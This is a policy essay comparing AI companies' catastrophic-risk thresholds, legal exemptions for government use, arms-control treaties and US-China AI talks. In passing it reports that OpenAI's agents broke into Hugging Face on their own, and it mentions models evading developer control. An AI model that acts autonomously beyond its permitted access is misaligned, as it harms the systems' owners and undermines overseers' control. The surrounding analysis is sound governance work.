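Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish the levels of AI ability at which they call for stronger safeguards. The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was coming, but OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version in September.

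| Company | Threshold | Who might cause the harm | Where states come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Not named |
| Anthropic | New chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | A well-resourced team | Not named, though a state programme could qualify |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | The AI system | Governments may later rely on such systems |
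| Anthropic | Automated research | Any user, company insiders or the AI system | Users "backed by top-tier states" |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, High | Novices | Not named; the stated risk is terrorism by non-state actors |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, Critical | Experts, or an AI system working alone | Not named |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High and Critical | Nobody in particular | Military systems are possible targets |
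| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Actors with low to medium resources | Not named |
| Google | Cyberattacks | Nobody in particular | States might want to steal the model |
| Google | Harmful manipulation | Nobody in particular | Not named |

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is the hardest to classify. It concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide the work. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of top programmes. Many governments could assemble such a team, so CB-2 covers some state programmes without naming them.

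An earlier version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was more explicit, applying the higher weapons threshold to AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By the spring of 2026, the wording referred to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic replaced that wording with the present test in May and called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*.

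The wording made a practical difference the next month. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Both can be true because a model can save a team a lot of work without replacing its best specialist. But significant help to well-resourced attackers sounds close to what the 2025 threshold described, and Anthropic expected that threshold to require security good enough to stop states from stealing the model. For CB-2, the company itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request, and it leaves stronger security to a set of recommendations for the whole industry.

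Those existing protections are mainly meant to stop attackers "with relatively modest resources and expertise", as Anthropic put it in February. They matter because recent models seem to help such people. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of one of the company's model reports, lists Claude Mythos Preview as probably having crossed the CB-1 threshold.

Google considers states mainly as actors that might steal its models. It acknowledges that they might want a model that is very good at cyberattacks, but for such a model it recommends security aimed at insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Its reasons are that defenders could also automate their work and that stronger security would slow innovation. Google recommends protection against the ordinary operations of leading state hackers only for a model that could fully automate its AI research, and adds that this would do little good unless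 the whole industry did the same.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the only one that names states among the users who might cause a catastrophe. It covers AI that could do the work of large research teams in fields such as weapons development, where rapid progress might upset the global balance of power. Anthropic recommends that developers who reach this threshold show that no user, even one backed by a leading state, has become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It recommends they show the same for their own staff, including the chief executive. This addresses some fears about coups and arms races, but Anthropic says it can't promise to meet these recommendations unless its competitors do too.

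OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks do not specify who the attacker is. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A criminal or a spy agency could use that ability equally well. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists state-backed attacks among the growing threats. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, organizes safeguards by the stage of a model's life, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release.

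### Why companies start with novices

The main reason is that states have less to gain from a public model, because a government with laboratories and trained staff doesn't need a chatbot to explain basic techniques. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that helping people who have basic training "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to do this kind of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

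OpenAI made a version of this reasoning into a formal test. The company tracks a danger closely only if the harm is "net new", meaning that the same attacker could not have done it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Making nerve agents with AI's help would not be net new for a government that could already make them in 2021, but it might be for a chemistry graduate. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes slow commercial harms like those of tobacco.

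This reasoning works for abilities that states already have but is weaker for new ones, because a large relative gain can be a small absolute gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a state programme's chance of making a new weapon from 50% to 60%, and a graduate's from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The graduate's chance rises tenfold and the state's by a fifth. But if each group made 1,000 attempts, AI would add 100 successes by states and 0.9 by graduates. Graduates would have to try more than 111 times as often as states for AI to add more successes by graduates.

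A company can also refuse a novice more easily than it can refuse a government. It can block a novice's question or close the account, but a government can negotiate a contract with looser rules, as the United States did for Claude Gov. A government can also put legal pressure on a company in its territory, steal the model, or pay for one of its own.

Novices are also easier to study, because researchers can pay undergraduates to take part in a trial but can't recruit the staff of a secret weapons programme. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Companies can test what AI adds to that work only if governments share what they know.

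These frameworks focus on people who have killed relatively few and barely cover the governments that have killed the most. That is a good reason not to read the thresholds as a ranking of dangers. It is a weaker objection to the thresholds themselves, because they exist to trigger safeguards that a company controls, such as chatbot filters, which would not have stopped Stalin.

Companies do control which governments they sell to and on what terms. An Anthropic officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, but the policy covers so little of what governments might do that the review may not catch much. Anthropic's two restrictions on the Pentagon came from its usage rules and its contract, and its capability thresholds did not require them.

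### What the laws exempt

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. (A million deaths is 20,000 times as many.) The incident must involve one of these:

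- expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, in either case without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", but not risks from foreign governments or from unlawful acts by the American one. If a foreign army used a Californian model to design a biological weapon, the definition would still cover the risk. But people often disagree about whether a secret military operation was lawful, and a company can't easily find out.

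Even without the exemption, the law would not cover many government uses of AI. If an air force used a model to choose bombing targets and officers approved each strike, the strikes would fall outside the definition even if they killed thousands of people, because the model would not be helping with one of the listed weapons, acting without oversight or escaping control.

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. A system with both military and civilian uses must follow the Act in its civilian uses. The Act also limits what governments can do outside these exempt purposes. It bans social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour and then treats them worse in unrelated matters, and it restricts police use of live facial recognition.

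California has no constitutional power to regulate the federal government's military operations, and the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member state, so these exemptions do not show that lawmakers consider governments safe. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention explicitly addresses how public authorities use AI, but it also excludes matters of national defence.

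International law covers governments' military use of AI. The Geneva Conventions protect civilians whatever weapon an army uses, and a 1977 addition requires the countries that joined it to check whether each new weapon is legal. But armies carry out these checks themselves and rarely publish them.

The laws therefore lead companies to focus even more on private attackers. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to comply with both California's law and the EU's code of practice. The framework sorts risks into tiers, and the middle tiers cover helping "small organizations" carry out cyberattacks and helping novices with biological or chemical weapons.

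The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to an official scientific assessment of these risks. It divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no separate category for governments. Its discussion of cyberattacks covers both criminals and state-linked attackers. Its discussion of biological weapons focuses mainly on novices, partly because several companies added safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop such weapons. The report does not assess whether states or small groups are the larger danger.

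Governments nominated the panel that advised on the report, which may make a blunt comparison awkward. Another, simpler explanation is that the report covers general-purpose AI, whereas many military systems do one narrow job, and that its contributors had far more published research to draw on about chatbots and students than about how armies use classified software.

### Treaties that bind governments

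Governments have accepted treaty limits on their most dangerous weapons before, and those treaties are a useful test of how reliable such promises are.

| Treaty | What it forbids | Main success | A serious failure | How others check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Acquiring nuclear weapons, for all but five members | Only nine countries have them | North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 | Inspectors track nuclear material |
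| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Developing, making or keeping biological weapons | No country openly has them | The Soviet Union secretly kept its huge programme going | No inspectors |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons | Members destroyed all the stocks they declared, about 72,000 tonnes | Syria's government used sarin after joining | Inspectors visit military sites and private chemical plants |

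The nuclear treaty did better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. Nuclear weapons also spread less because the United States promised to defend its allies, who then had less need for their own, and because the weapons were expensive to build.

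The treaty also makes a large exception for five countries, which may keep their weapons as long as they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. More than half a century later, all five still have them. The last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the nuclear treaty, and A. Q. Khan, a scientist in Pakistan's programme, sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

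Inspection explains some of the difference between the other two treaties. The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention, then violated it for about two decades, partly because the treaty didn't provide for inspections. Negotiators spent years designing an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss violations and expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. AI companies could object to inspections of their data centres on the same grounds.

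Chemical inspectors couldn't prevent the Syrian attacks, but they helped establish who was responsible. They are also a better precedent for AI than nuclear inspectors, because private companies make most of the world's chemicals for ordinary purposes, and inspectors have to look for weapons work among legitimate business. A treaty that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness as nuclear inspections in Iraq before 1991, when inspectors regularly visited declared sites and missed a weapons programme elsewhere.

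Anthropic writes in one of its recommendations that once a credible safety regime exists, developers need not treat its members as threats to each other's models. That is reasonable if "credible" includes inspections that would catch cheating, since the Soviet case shows that a signature alone does little to ensure compliance.

### Whether government control raised the risk

Tabarrok used nuclear weapons as evidence that government control makes technology more dangerous. The treaties complicate his argument because "government control" can mean that a government owns a weapon, that it restricts what its citizens may do, or that governments restrict one another.

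Government ownership of nuclear weapons raised the risk of catastrophe, because no private company was going to build thousands of hydrogen bombs. The treaties then lowered the risk by limiting how many governments could start a nuclear war and by eliminating some weapons. If each nuclear-armed country had an independent 0.2% chance of starting a nuclear war in any given year, the annual risk would be zero with no such countries, about 1.8% with nine and about 4.9% with 25.

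The effect of controls on citizens is harder to judge. Guarding nuclear material has probably helped keep bombs out of private hands, although governments are also the reason so much of it exists.

The pattern of successes does support him on one point. Governments gave up biological and chemical weapons, which their generals considered unreliable, much more readily than nuclear weapons, which they valued. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, when the United States already had a large nuclear arsenal. The best example of a country that gave up something valuable is Ukraine, which traded the nuclear weapons on its territory for assurances about its borders. It never had full operational control of those weapons, and Russia has since invaded it twice. Other governments will remember that if anyone asks them to give up an advantage in AI.

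If this pattern holds for AI, governments will agree to ban uses they don't much want, such as helping terrorists with biological weapons, and resist limits on uses that might decide a war, such as planning military operations and finding enemy submarines.

### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China took a small step in September 2026 by agreeing to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House expected the talks to take place by November.

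*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two match closely, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither quoted passage limits what either country may build or do.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen the following week. The article also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Tabarrok and Abiri would expect that attitude from a government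 in a race.

The channel could still be useful. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, gave leaders a way to clear up misunderstandings, though it removed no missiles. The incidents of 2026 show why AI might need something similar. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company on their own, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could easily mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. A quick message explaining what had happened might prevent retaliation.

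For that to work, Washington would first have to know about the break-in. OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about the intrusion into its health portal, and for much of that time the company hadn't noticed it. Beijing would also have to believe the explanation, which any government that had ordered an attack would have reason to give too. The channel therefore needs companies to report incidents quickly and some evidence that the other side can check. It would not help against a government that used AI to kill people on purpose.

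### What an assessment of governments would have to measure

Righetti's estimate excludes states, and the companies' thresholds mostly do too. Including states would require different measurements.

The most straightforward thing to measure is what AI adds to a competent organisation, which researchers could test by giving experienced teams realistic planning or intelligence problems. They should score the absolute change in what the team can do, because a ratio makes strong actors' gains look small. For air strikes, they would want the number of strikes and the number of civilians killed in each, since AI could lower one and raise the other.

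Repression and coups depend less on technical skill than on how many people a ruler needs. An assessor could count how many analysts it takes to watch a million people, or how many officers would have to cooperate in an illegal order, and track those numbers as a government adopts AI. A fall from thousands to a few dozen would be a warning, even if the government had done nothing wrong yet. The assessor would also want to know whether courts can block the government within days, and whether the company that supplies the model can see how the government uses it and can switch it off.

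Intentions are the hardest part to assess, because no trial can measure them. Forecasters could estimate them from a government's past conduct, the independence of its courts and its military plans, but their estimates would probably vary as widely as those about lone attackers did. An assessment could at least give results for a range of assumptions and show which conclusions hold under all of them.

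It would also have to measure what all available models together let the government do, since the Pentagon can turn to other vendors. If each company looks only at its own product, each will keep finding that its contribution is small.

It isn't clear who could carry out such an assessment. The companies want government contracts, governments would be judging themselves, and most of the evidence is classified. In many democracies, the legislature's intelligence committee already has the legal right to see some of that evidence, so it could start by assessing its own country's armed forces, but no comparable body has access to China's.
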